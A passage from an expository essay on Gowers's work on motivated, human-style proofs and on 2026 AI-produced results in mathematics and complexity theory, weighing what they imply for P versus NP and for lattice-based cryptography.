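Gowers answers that mathematicians look at only a tiny fraction of all statements, and that their proofs have much more structure than the definition of a formal proof requires. A satisfying assignment for a large SAT formula is a proof with little structure. It may be a list of 100 truth values, with no reason for any of them except that the whole list works. Gowers wonders whether some concise mathematical statements have bizarre, idea-free proofs that nobody will ever discover because the search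 would take too long.

This answer would be circular if "structured" just meant "of the kind people can find". To avoid this, one has to describe the structure without mentioning people, for instance by listing a few types of step that are enough to generate the proofs.

Gowers was also puzzled by how little mathematicians backtrack, that is, abandon a line of attack and return to an earlier point. They do make wrong guesses, but a guess that fails for a known reason can rule out many others. Someone who tries 2, and sees that it fails because it is even, won't try 4, 6 and 8. Gowers therefore discouraged his programs from searching through "silly" options that no person would consider, even if the computer had time for them. He wrote that allowing such searches would avoid the central question.

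### Taking the rabbit out of the hat

Published proofs often introduce a crucial object without explaining how anyone thought of it. Gowers calls a proof "justified", or in later work "motivated", if it comes with a plausible account of how someone might have had the idea. He admits he has no precise definition.

*Motivated proofs* (2020) has a simple example, the theorem that every odd number is a difference of two squares. A textbook proof might be that every odd number has the form 2k + 1, which equals (k + 1)² − k². This proof is complete, but a reader may wonder where k + 1 and k came from. To find them, we can look for x and y such that x² − y² = 2k + 1. The left side is (x − y)(x + y), so it is enough that x − y = 1 and x + y = 2k + 1. Solving these gives x = k + 1 and y = k.

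Gowers (2022), in *Outline of a proof-finding algorithm*, shows how a program could do something similar. A set of points is closed if every point outside it is the center of some ball that contains no point of the set. The program has to prove that if A and B are closed, so is the set of all points that belong to A or B. Slightly shortened, it proceeds like this:

1. It replaces "closed" in the goal with the definition. For any point x outside both sets, it now needs a radius δ such that the ball of radius δ around x misses both.
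2. A is closed, so some ball around x, of radius α, misses A. In the same way, some ball of radius β misses B.
3. The program can't see what δ should be, so it leaves δ open and carries on. It considers any point y whose distance from x is less than δ. It needs y to be outside A and outside B.
4. By step 2, this is true if the distance from x to y is less than both α and β.
5. That distance is less than δ, so it is enough if δ ≤ α and δ ≤ β.
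6. The smaller of α and β meets both conditions, so the program chooses this for δ.

For example, let A be the numbers from 0 to 1, B the numbers from 3 to 4, and x = 1.5. Then we can take α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, so δ = 0.5. A textbook would probably begin with "let δ be the smaller of α and β", before the reader can see why. The program doesn't have to guess this choice, because it treats δ as a metavariable, a placeholder that it fills in after working out which conditions the value must satisfy.

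The program also needs a rule for choosing its next step, and Gowers describes a list of priorities. The program first tidies up, then draws consequences from what is already known. It unpacks a definition as something of a last resort, and uses metavariables when it is stuck. On routine problems like this one, the list is enough to find a proof without backtracking.

Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) wrote an earlier program, called ROBOT, that used such a list and produced proofs in ordinary English. Granville recounts that thousands of readers tried to tell its proofs from those written by people. Ganesalingam and Gowers argued that ROBOT could not have produced human-style output without closely mirroring how mathematicians think. Language models have since made this argument much less convincing, because they learned to write in a human style from examples of such writing.

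Harder proofs were more difficult to motivate. ROBOT couldn't prove that f(A ∩ B) = f(A) ∩ f(B) when f never sends two different points to the same place, which is an exercise for first-year students. Gowers's *Minutes* (2022) of the group's meetings also record an attempt to motivate a proof of the intermediate value theorem, that a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must cross zero. One approach is to repeatedly halve the interval, each time keeping a half in which the curve goes from below zero to above it. This was the easiest approach to motivate, but the group still found it hard to explain why anyone would then think to look at the limit of the left endpoints.

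Ideas that come from memory are another problem. Suppose we want a number that isn't a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Avoiding the solutions of any one equation is easy, but we have to avoid the solutions of infinitely many at once. An experienced mathematician may remember that it helps to show that each condition excludes only a "small" set, with "small" defined so that a list of small sets can't cover everything. Here each equation has finitely many solutions, and we can list the equations, so some number solves none of them.

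Gowers discusses the general form of this trick in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (2022) and suggests storing the trick itself in the program's library of known results. He worries slightly that this is cheating, since a programmer could add a new principle every time the program failed to see something. But he is reassured because he thinks a student who asked how anyone came up with the proof would find the explanation convincing. Even if he is right, we still don't know how many such principles a mathematician knows. If there are hundreds of thousands, Azerbayev's objection that the human method may be too complicated for anyone to write down still applies.

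### From hand-written rules to training data

By September 2025 the project had funded several PhD students and a couple of postdocs, and its emphasis had shifted. In *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers announced a public collection of proofs for training AI systems, with a target of about 1,000 entries in two years. Contributors would build each proof on a website that doesn't let them type in formulas. They can only select expressions already on the screen, click buttons and choose from short menus, which makes it hard to include an unmotivated step.

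The project also began to use ChatGPT, although it had originally set out to do without such technology. The website has to identify which theorems would naturally come to a mathematician's mind, and Gowers's rule of thumb is that a theorem is obvious if ChatGPT suggests it early. When he told ChatGPT that he had a function f and wanted to show that f(z) = 1 for some z, its second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem. Under the original plan, researchers would have had to write rules for identifying obvious theorems.

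The University of Cambridge's *Towards a database of motivated proofs* reports that in March 2026 the group had a working prototype, which Gowers described as very preliminary. In the abstract of another talk, the Isaac Newton Institute's *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?*, he still defends the study of human methods, "but more tentatively". Azerbayev's forecast has so far held up well. The questions were fruitful, but trained models were the first to prove hard theorems.

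The argument for the database was that AI had the wrong kind of data. Mathematicians leave their failed guesses out of their papers, so a model trained on papers is trained on ideas that appear with no explanation of how they were found. When a problem is too hard for it, the model produces unexplained ideas of its own and argues falsely that they work. Gowers thought that this kind of data suited a method he called "guess and check", and that models trained on it would reach a plateau and struggle with research-level problems. Eight months later, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced PhD-level research for him in about an hour, and he revised his estimate.

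### Many attempts or a better nose

In August 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced its ten solutions, Gowers noted that nearly all of the most famous problems AI had solved were settled by counterexamples. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) argues that "counterexample" is surprisingly hard to define, and compares two theorems to show why.

- **Vinogradov:** There is a number N such that every odd number above N is a sum of three primes.
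- **Gluskin:** There is a number c > 0 such that, for every n, there are two n-dimensional normed spaces at distance at least cn from each other.

A normed space has a way of measuring length, which we can picture as a convex shape symmetric about its center. To find the distance between two such shapes, we stretch and tilt one until it fits inside the other as snugly as possible. The distance is the factor by which we must then enlarge it to contain the other. For a circle and a square, this is √2. In n dimensions the distance is never more than n, and in 1981 Gluskin showed that the distance between certain random shapes is within a constant factor of n.

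Both theorems say that there is a number for which some statement holds for every n. Vinogradov's theorem could count as a counterexample to the claim that, however large N is, some odd number above N is not a sum of three primes, but nobody would describe it that way, because the hard part is dealing with an arbitrary large n, and N is an afterthought. In Gluskin's theorem the hard part is finding the two spaces, so mathematicians do think of it as an example. A theorem's logical form doesn't show which part is hard. Proving a general theorem also involves searching for things, such as a useful lemma or a stronger statement to prove by induction.

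Gowers therefore suggests that models are good at problems where it helps to know a lot of mathematics and make many attempts, and doubts that they have a special talent for counterexamples. One can often find an example by testing standard ones, or by choosing an object at random and showing that it probably works. Other methods require more judgment, such as improving a guess after working out why it fails, or trying to prove the opposite and seeing where the attempt fails. These methods work only for someone who can tell whether they are making progress, an ability Gowers calls "nose".

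People would then have an advantage on problems whose solutions lie deep in a highly branching search tree. If each step offers ten choices, a machine that tries ideas a million times faster than a person can search only six levels deeper in the same time. Gowers points out that a fast machine with broad knowledge also has less need to learn to prune. He suggests that the models' methods may be extremely inefficient by human standards, even though the combinatorial explosion has not shown up yet.

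Gowers's evidence is mostly impressions. Experts are often amazed by an AI solution at first, then decide that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) calls one of the August results, the first example of a non-sofic group, "simple" and "easy-to-describe", although group theorists had wanted such an example for years. When Gowers discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. He found this promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress.

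The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that Gowers is less skeptical than others have portrayed him. He thinks that models may develop a sense of which approaches are promising within a year or two. He proposes a comparison with the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem as a way to recognize when this has happened.

The problem concerns cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line. FunSearch later found a record example of one. There are 3ⁿ points to choose from in n dimensions, and before 2016 the best upper bound on the size of a cap set was smaller than this only by a factor slightly larger than n. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt lowered the bound to about 2.756ⁿ with a short argument about polynomials. In 100 dimensions this is nearly 5,000 times smaller than 3ⁿ. People quickly began exploring what else the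 method could do. It was completely different from anything Gowers had thought of trying, and an AI proof that surprised him as much would convince him.

### The proofs of October and November

Some of Gowers's August observations were soon out of date. Most of the results that OpenAI released in October were general proofs, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. But Gowers's hypothesis was about how models search, and he had never said that they could find only counterexamples.

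The later proofs show that models prune a great deal. If there were two serious options per page, a 199-page paper like the one on the zeta function would be one of 2¹⁹⁹ (about 8 × 10⁵⁹) possible routes. Many routes may lead to a proof. For example, the two AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP give different bounds, as Aaronson notes, so they are probably different arguments. But even if a trillion trillion routes succeeded, a blind search would have almost no chance of finding one. A language model prunes with every word it writes, because it assigns nearly all possible continuations a probability close to zero. It is less clear whether it prunes as well as a good mathematician.

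The Riemann hypothesis can't settle this, because Alpöge, a good mathematician, helped with the pruning when he chose the approach.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, is a better example. Dana Moshkovitz had found the paper impossible to read without AI help. In her first reaction, which Aaronson reproduces, she compared it to the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", with a lot of name-dropping of earlier research. She then spent weeks studying it with an AI model and with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture.

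By the end of October Moshkovitz could explain the main idea, and *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) includes her summary. The proof needs a code, a way of writing a message with enough redundancy that one can test it by reading only a few symbols. Earlier attempts with two well-known codes had stalled. The AI model constructed a new code, which Moshkovitz thinks of as "Hadamard with a noise test" (Hadamard is one of the two older codes). She also found ingredients that might be useful elsewhere, including a simple quadratic expression that behaves "like a linear" one.

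Much of the proof's strangeness seems to have come from how it was written. Experts found a new idea in it that they could describe in familiar terms. This counts in the proof's favor on Gowers's test, since he wants methods that are surprising at first but seem natural in hindsight. The proof also settled a major conjecture, and experts are already writing more readable versions. But Moshkovitz doesn't compare it with the cap-set proof, and Gowers's test depends on his own surprise, not other people's reactions.

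People had been making progress on the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumors of an AI proof. Another November result fits Gowers's original description even better. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes the proof of a 2009 conjecture by him and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. Four computer scientists have already written what Aaronson calls a beautiful-looking exposition of the proof, and he thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves in a few more years.

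The earlier disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture has led to the most further work. Improvements followed within weeks. According to Aaronson's *Archive for May, 2026*, the disproof also directly inspired a counterexample to a different conjecture, which people constructed almost entirely by themselves. This resembles the flurry of work after the cap-set proof, but Gowers already knew about the unit distance result when he proposed his test in August and evidently didn't think it was enough.

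Human proofs also become simpler after other people have studied them, so a later, shorter proof need not mean that the original search was clumsy. Nathanson, a number theorist, once constructed certain sets of whole numbers using powers of 2, although smaller numbers would have worked. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) thinks that Nathanson missed this because the improvement becomes obvious only when one describes the construction differently.

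### Ideas borrowed from people

ChatGPT found that improvement in 17 minutes. Nathanson studied how many different sums come from adding two numbers in a set of k whole numbers, where a number may be added to itself. For k = 3, the set {0, 1, 2} gives five sums, from 0 to 4, while {0, 1, 3} gives six. Nathanson showed that numbers below 2ᵏ are enough to produce every possible count, and asked whether smaller ones would do. ChatGPT replaced his powers of 2 with a set of smaller numbers whose sums are also all different, so the largest number needed grows only like k². For k = 20, that is some multiple of 400 rather than about a million.

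Mathematicians had known about such compact sets for decades. This supports the objection that AI models aren't creative because they rearrange what people have already thought of. Gowers reports that when an AI argument looks clever, it often turns out to have precedents. He adds that a lot of good human mathematics also consists of combining existing knowledge.

He then tried a harder version of Nathanson's problem, with sums of more than two numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had solved it using sequences that grow exponentially, such as 1, 4, 16, 64, because they produce only a few coincidences between sums, such as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0. ChatGPT started with much smaller numbers u₁, u₂, u₃, chosen so that their sums never coincide, and added 4u₁, 4u₂, 4u₃ to the set. This gives about half as many coincidences of the same type, which is enough, and the numbers no longer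 grow exponentially. Methods for constructing the u's go back to 1938, but Rajagopal called the idea of using them here "completely original" as far as he could tell, and said he would have been very proud to come up with it after a week or two.

If using old ingredients ruled out creativity, the cap-set proof would not be creative either. Gowers mentions that Ellenberg and Gijswijt got the idea of using polynomials from a paper by Croot, Lev and Pach on a closely related problem. Mathematicians don't think less of the proof for that.

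People and models still learn differently. A model's training data covers far more mathematics than anyone could read, so an idea that seems new to every expert may come from an obscure paper in another field. Gowers admits this makes his test hard to apply. He also thinks people learn research largely by doing it, while models are trained mostly on finished proofs. But models can also learn by doing, through reinforcement learning. AlphaProof, for instance, learned mainly from proofs it found itself, although most of the problems came from people.

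Gowers suggests an experiment in which researchers take weaker models, shield them to some extent from the mathematical literature, and see what kinds of problems they can solve. For example, they could train a model only on texts from before 2016 and ask it for a better bound on cap sets. It would be impressive if the model succeeded, because it could not have read the answer. If it failed, the result would be hard to interpret, since a weaker model might simply lack the ability, and most mathematicians who could read everything written before 2016 didn't find the proof either.

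He also proposes changing the training rewards to penalize a model for exploring too many dead ends or taking an answer from the literature. If the model then solved different kinds of problems, this would suggest that current models prune less than they could because nothing in their training makes them prune more.

### What the method says about the mind

If a program that was not trained on human work searched as people do and got stuck in the same places, that would be the best evidence that it and people follow a similar procedure. ROBOT is an example, because its rules were written by hand, but it solved only routine exercises. A model trained on Gowers's database would be weaker evidence, since it might only have learned to imitate accounts of how people think.

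Even if mathematicians and AI systems use different methods, the human method could still be an algorithm. A mathematician who can try only a few ideas a day has to choose them carefully, while a model that can try thousands has less need to. Programmers make the same kind of trade-off when they write chess programs for slow and fast computers. Mathematicians' better judgment about which ideas to try might therefore be what one should expect from a slow computer that has had a lot of practice. It might also be something that no computer has, but people's skill at ruling out bad ideas isn't evidence for this unless there is some reason to think a program couldn't learn it.

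## What AI results reveal about P versus NP

AI models can now find a 199-page proof among an astronomical number of dead ends. That does not show that an efficient method exists for finding every short proof. Such a method would mean that P = NP. The same systems might also settle the question by proving P = NP or P ≠ NP.

### Whether AI proofs are evidence that P = NP

Any finite number of solved problems is compatible with either answer to P versus NP, because a program could store all the solutions in a table. The successes would still be evidence that P = NP if they were more likely in a world where that is true, but it is hard to see why they would be, since they don't require a fast algorithm for SAT. Mathematicians chose the problems, the models learned from centuries of human proofs, and OpenAI's model still failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried before the October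 release.

We would learn more from how a program's running time grows on problems designed to be hard. For example, we could write SAT formulas whose solutions are secret encryption keys, and run one program on longer and longer keys. If its time is proportional to the cube of the key length, each doubling of the length multiplies the time by eight. If the time for a key of k bits is proportional to 2^(k/10), going from 100 to 200 bits multiplies it by about a thousand, and going from 200 to 400 by about a million. A long series of eightfold increases would not prove that P = NP, since the growth could speed up later, but it would astonish most specialists. The trials that OpenAI and DeepMind reported count solved problems and don't measure how running time grows.

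A general collapse of cryptography would also be evidence that P = NP. If P = NP, an efficient program can find any key that it can recognize as correct. Breaking one code is much weaker evidence, because its designers may have chosen the wrong problem. In the 1980s Levin described a single function that is one-way if any function is, so a fast way to invert it would break every code that depends on one-way functions. Even then P might differ from NP, as in Impagliazzo's hypothetical worlds Heuristica and Pessiland.

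The algorithms that AI found in October are a more serious reason for doubt. They include the new method for SAT and two for problems that many researchers thought could not be solved any faster. One of these problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The best previous method took about n² steps, and an Anthropic model supplied the key idea for one that takes n^1.9992. This saves less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers, but it refutes the conjecture that no exponent below 2 is possible.

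People had believed these assumptions largely because many researchers had tried and failed to refute them, which is also a common reason for believing P ≠ NP. Two years earlier, Gasarch had given another reason to believe P ≠ NP, which is that a fast algorithm for SAT would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Nothing comparable supports the 3SUM conjecture, which has only 15 to 20 known equivalents.

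After the SAT result, Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. This reduced his odds from about 32:1 to 19:1, so he treated the result as roughly 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. The adjustment seems reasonable, because the algorithm removed one reason for confidence but its running time is still far from polynomial.

In *Things We Did Not Know How to Compute* (2023), Richard Lipton and his co-blogger Ken Regan had already considered a similar case. They imagined that an AI found a very fast algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. They asked whether this would support P = NP, but noted that neither result would imply the other. Nobody has shown that graph isomorphism is NP-complete, and P = NP would guarantee only some polynomial-time algorithm for it, perhaps a very slow one.

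### Optiland

AI may also provide much of what people hoped to get from P = NP without settling whether P = NP is true. Fortnow argued this in "Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible", a 2022 survey in *Communications of the ACM* (discussed in Lipton 2021, *Make A Trillion Dollars*). He later summarized the argument on the blog Computational Complexity, writing that we were heading towards Optiland, with "all of the goodies of P = NP, without losing cryptography".

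In 2022 he noted that machine learning still had trouble adding up long lists of numbers, and he thought we were a long way from an AI system that could fill in the details of one of his papers and verify the proofs. In November 2026 he admitted that he had failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves within five years.

Optiland sounds like Heuristica, where NP problems are easy on average, but Computational Complexity's *rethinking hueristica* (2024) explains why Optiland can't be Heuristica. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, so secure codes can't exist in Heuristica. In Optiland, the problems that come up in practice are easy, but the ones cryptographers generate are hard. Fortnow doesn't know how to define "in practice" mathematically. Researchers who work on SAT solvers had suggested to him that the hard problems are the ones people design to be hard.

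One of his readers gave a partly social explanation. It is easy to write small formulas that defeat every SAT solver, but the people who program the solvers don't care about them, and people with practical problems learn to avoid them. Cryptographers, however, look for whatever the solvers can't handle. Another reader remarked that researchers rarely publish the failures of SAT solvers, which makes Optiland look bigger than it is.

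Fortnow (2026) suggests in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that learned models cope with complexity by using probabilities. Suppose a text contains the product of two secret primes, followed by the smaller prime. Predicting that prime's digits exactly would mean factoring the product. If factoring is hard, a model that treats most of the digits as random will predict them about as well as any efficient program can. It can therefore model the rest of the text very well without being able to break encryption based on such products.

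Fortnow now asks what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. One answer is that if P = NP with a practical algorithm, failing to find a proof of a given length would show that none exists. Mathematicians would then learn something about each of the more than 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve.

### The attack on lattice cryptography

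Optiland also requires that codes remain unbroken. That condition was tested on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models found the attack and that the company sees no real-world risk at present.

The standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. NIST, the US standards agency, chose them to remain safe when quantum computers become large enough to break RSA. Both rely on linear equations with small errors. Suppose the secret is x = 4 and y = 9, and we keep only remainders after division by 17. Then 5x + 3y is 13 and 2x + 11y is 5. Anyone could use these results to find x and y with school algebra, so we publish 14 and 4 instead, each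 off by one. Solving the equations now gives x = 14 and y = 4, which is not the secret. With hundreds of unknowns, there are also too many possible secrets to try.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding the secret is equivalent to finding the lattice point closest to a given point. To save space, the standards use structured lattices, in which the coefficients of one equation determine those of many others, so a block with 256 rows and columns needs only 256 numbers instead of 65,536. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical earlier attacks ignored this structure, whereas the new one exploits it.

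For a fixed number of blocks, the attack takes n^(O(log n)) steps on a quantum computer, where O(log n) means at most some constant times log n. This is quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. The constant makes a large difference in practice. For n = 256, n^(log n) is 2⁶⁴ if the logarithm is base 2, but a constant of 16 in the exponent would raise that to 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already infeasible.

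The attack's advantage appears as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and add more blocks when users want more security. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. It recommends that organizations continue switching to the standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) is more critical of the choice of structured lattices. He recalls asking in 2022 why people didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a safer problem. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

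None of this is evidence that P = NP. The algorithm needs a quantum computer, while P is defined in terms of ordinary ones, and nobody has shown that the lattice problems used in cryptography are NP-hard. Finding the exact closest point in an arbitrary lattice is NP-hard, and so is getting fairly close to the best answer. Yuen mentions a new hardness result of this type among OpenAI's August proofs. But cryptography relies on an easier version, which only requires telling whether a given point is very near the lattice or much farther away.

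In 2004 Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev proved that if the two distances differ by a factor of about √n or more, where n is now the lattice's dimension, both answers have short certificates. If this version were NP-hard, every unsatisfiable formula would also have a short certificate of its unsatisfiability, because we could translate the formula into a lattice question and use the certificate for that question. Most complexity theorists doubt this, so they don't expect these lattice problems to be NP-hard. A practical attack on ML-KEM would therefore damage Optiland but leave P versus NP open.

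The same would probably be true of some discoveries that AI companies have not published. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies said in a joint statement on December 2 that these discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda (2026), an engineer, infers from the accompanying advice in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that a common type of elliptic-curve encryption is probably broken or much weaker than people thought, though this is not an official finding. Elliptic-curve problems aren't known to be NP-hard either.

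### Fortnow's case that no proof is near

In June 2026, shortly after the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, Fortnow argued on the blog Computational Complexity that nobody would prove P = NP or P ≠ NP in his lifetime, with or without AI. His main reason was that polynomial-time algorithms can work in bizarre ways and don't have to search for anything.

Fortnow gave an example from Gasarch about finding k people in a network who all know one another. One can write the network as a table of zeros and ones and compute numbers from it called eigenvalues. Fortnow wrote that, for all anyone knows, such a group exists whenever the p-th and q-th eigenvalues differ by more than 1/k for some primes p and q. This method doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP would also have to rule out all the equally strange ones.

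A reader objected that Turing also had to rule out infinitely many algorithms, and did so with a short proof. Turing's technique, simulating a program and doing the opposite of what it predicts, is called diagonalization. Fortnow's answer to this approach is the relativization barrier, which Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay discovered in 1975. They imagined giving every program access to the same oracle, a black box that answers questions of some fixed type in one step. Arguments that only simulate programs still work, because one can simulate a program with an oracle just as easily if one has the oracle too. But the answer to P versus NP depends on the oracle:

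- **An oracle that makes them equal.** Let the box solve any problem that a program could solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Trying every certificate takes a long time but little memory, so the box can answer every question in NP immediately.
- **An oracle that makes them different.** For each n, let the box accept either one secret string of n bits or none. Someone who knows the string can show with one query that it exists. A program without it may need 2ⁿ queries.

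An argument for P ≠ NP that works with every oracle would also work with an oracle for which P = NP, where its conclusion is false. So simulation and diagonalization can't settle the question by themselves. Fortnow added that other approaches had stalled at models of computation far weaker than full polynomial time.

Later results have weakened two of his supporting reasons. He wrote of a "huge chasm" between Erdős's conjectures and the Millennium Problems, but AI systems solved two Millennium Problems within months. He also complained that he couldn't get an AI to prove in Lean even that swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to any problem in P leaves it in P, but by October OpenAI had a Lean proof of a major theorem about NP-hardness.

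### Unique Games and L = BPL

That theorem was the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, where we keep only remainders after division by a prime p. If all the equations can hold at once, solving them is easy because we can choose a value for one variable and follow the equations to the others. But suppose the best solution satisfies only 99% of them. If the bad equations are scattered at random, a chain of 100 has about a 63% chance of containing one, and every value after it may be wrong. As stated in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026), the theorem is that finding values that satisfy even 1% of the equations is NP-hard if p is large enough.

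Many other results follow. One concerns the problem of dividing the people in a network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. A known efficient algorithm always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

But the theorem doesn't rule out efficient algorithms for these problems. If P = NP, all of them would be easy, and the theorem would still be true. It adds a lot to what we know about the consequences of P ≠ NP, but it doesn't bring a proof closer. It could even help someone prove P = NP, since an efficient way to satisfy 1% of the equations would now be enough.

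L = BPL, another of the October results, means that if a program with very little memory can solve a problem by making random choices, some program with about as little memory can solve it without them. Aaronson writes that its truth was never in serious doubt. The release contained no proof of P ≠ NP or of P = BPP, the polynomial-time counterpart of L = BPL, and he thought this was "surely not for lack of trying".

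### VP ≠ VNP and matrix multiplication

The November results came much closer, because they show that certain computations are impossible. VP ≠ VNP is about two functions of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of products that each contain one number from every row and column, and they differ only in the signs.

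Because of the signs, subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so subtractions like this can create zeros until the determinant is easy to calculate. If the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), subtracting three times the first row from the second gives (1, 2) and (0, −2). The determinant is −2 before and after, but the permanent drops from 10 to −2. This shortcut fails for the permanent, and the best known methods for calculating it take about 2ⁿ steps for n rows.

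Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. Anthropic's proof shows that at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations are needed, for some constant c. If c = 1 and the logarithm is base 2, this bound is n³ for n = 2²⁷ and n¹⁰ for n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The exponent of n keeps growing, though extremely slowly, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial.

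On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow describes what still separates VP ≠ VNP from P versus NP. Valiant's circuits can only add and multiply, so they can't look at the individual digits of a number and decide what to do next, as an ordinary program can. The permanent also corresponds to counting solutions, which may be harder than finding out whether one exists. A version of the theorem for ordinary circuits would show only that a restricted kind of circuit can't count solutions efficiently, and VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even that version.

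Fortnow also gives an example of how much easier algebra can be than logic. Deciding whether a logical formula is ever true is NP-complete, but we can test whether an algebraic circuit ever gives a nonzero result by trying random numbers. If the circuit computes a polynomial of degree 100 that is nonzero somewhere, and we choose each value at random from a million possibilities, we will get zero at most once in 10,000 tries on average.

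Both AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP use diagonalization, the technique that can't settle P versus NP by itself. Aaronson thinks this helped them avoid a different obstacle, the "natural proofs" barrier. Many attempts to show that a function is hard rely on a property that is easy to test, that most functions have and that easily computed functions lack. But if strong codes exist, they provide easily computed functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, so there is no such property. The safety of codes in Optiland therefore makes P ≠ NP harder to prove. Aaronson can't yet explain how the new proofs get around an algebraic version of relativization.

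The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion for n = 1,000. In October, OpenAI's model found a method with exponent 9/4 instead of 3. In November, a day after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, it proved that any method using only arithmetic needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, about 2.8 million for n = 1,000, so no such method can have a smaller exponent.

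Matrix multiplication is already in P, so this theorem doesn't separate P from any other complexity class. It is important because specialists had no idea how to prove such a bound. Gasarch writes that the possibility hadn't occurred to him, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving one to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Lipton and Regan guessed in 2023 that AI would favor better algorithms over proofs that none exist, and by the end of November 2026 it had produced both.

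### Two forecasts

Fortnow changed his view of AI during the year but not his forecast for P versus NP. On November 4 he wrote on Computational Complexity that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, though he still thought P versus NP required new techniques that AI wouldn't come up with on its own. After VP ≠ VNP was proved, he called it a major step but still put P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine". On December 3 he compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. One would have to show that no neural network of reasonable size can find groups of mutual friends, whatever its internal numbers, and we don't understand why neural networks work as well as they do.

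Aaronson changed his mind within two months. In October he took some comfort that the greatest problems of his field remained unsolved. On November 24 he had no idea whether a proof of P ≠ NP would take a day or a year. The next day, after the matrix multiplication result, he wrote that for the first time he had a strong feeling that such a proof "is not far".

Fortnow has the better account of the obstacles, and nothing published so far overcomes them. But his claim that "nobody will find one in my lifetime" doesn't follow from "nobody has a viable approach", since nobody had an approach to the matrix multiplication bound either. Aaronson's feeling isn't strong evidence that a proof is imminent, because it is based on a few surprises in a single week, all in algebraic settings where the known barriers are weaker or less well understood. P ≠ NP could also be true but unprovable from the usual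 axioms, though Aaronson (2017) argued in *P ?= NP* that it is reasonable to conjecture that it is both true and provable.

### If a machine proved P ≠ NP

A machine that proved P ≠ NP would seem to contradict its own result, since it would have discovered a proof that machines can't discover proofs. Lipton and Regan come close to this idea when they call P ≠ NP "a limit of imagination" and suggest that unprecedented imagination by AI should make such a limit harder to prove.

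P ≠ NP implies only that every efficient program misses some short proofs, so a machine could prove P ≠ NP without contradicting the result. Similarly, in 1984 the computer scientists Robert Boyer and J Moore published a proof, checked by their theorem-proving program, that no program can decide for every program whether it stops. Their program could check this proof without being able to solve the halting problem.

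The machine could even help to find its own failures. Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma showed in 2005 how this works for any efficient program M that tries to solve SAT formulas. In simplified form, and assuming that M makes no random choices, the argument is:

1. Consider the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of n symbols that M fails to solve." A certificate is the formula together with an assignment that satisfies it, and we can check it by running M. We can therefore translate the statement into a SAT formula, Fₙ.
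2. If P ≠ NP, Fₙ is satisfiable for infinitely many n, because a table could repair finitely many failures.
3. Choose such an n and run M on Fₙ. If M solves it, the solution contains a formula that M can't solve. If M doesn't solve it, then Fₙ is itself a satisfiable formula that M can't solve.

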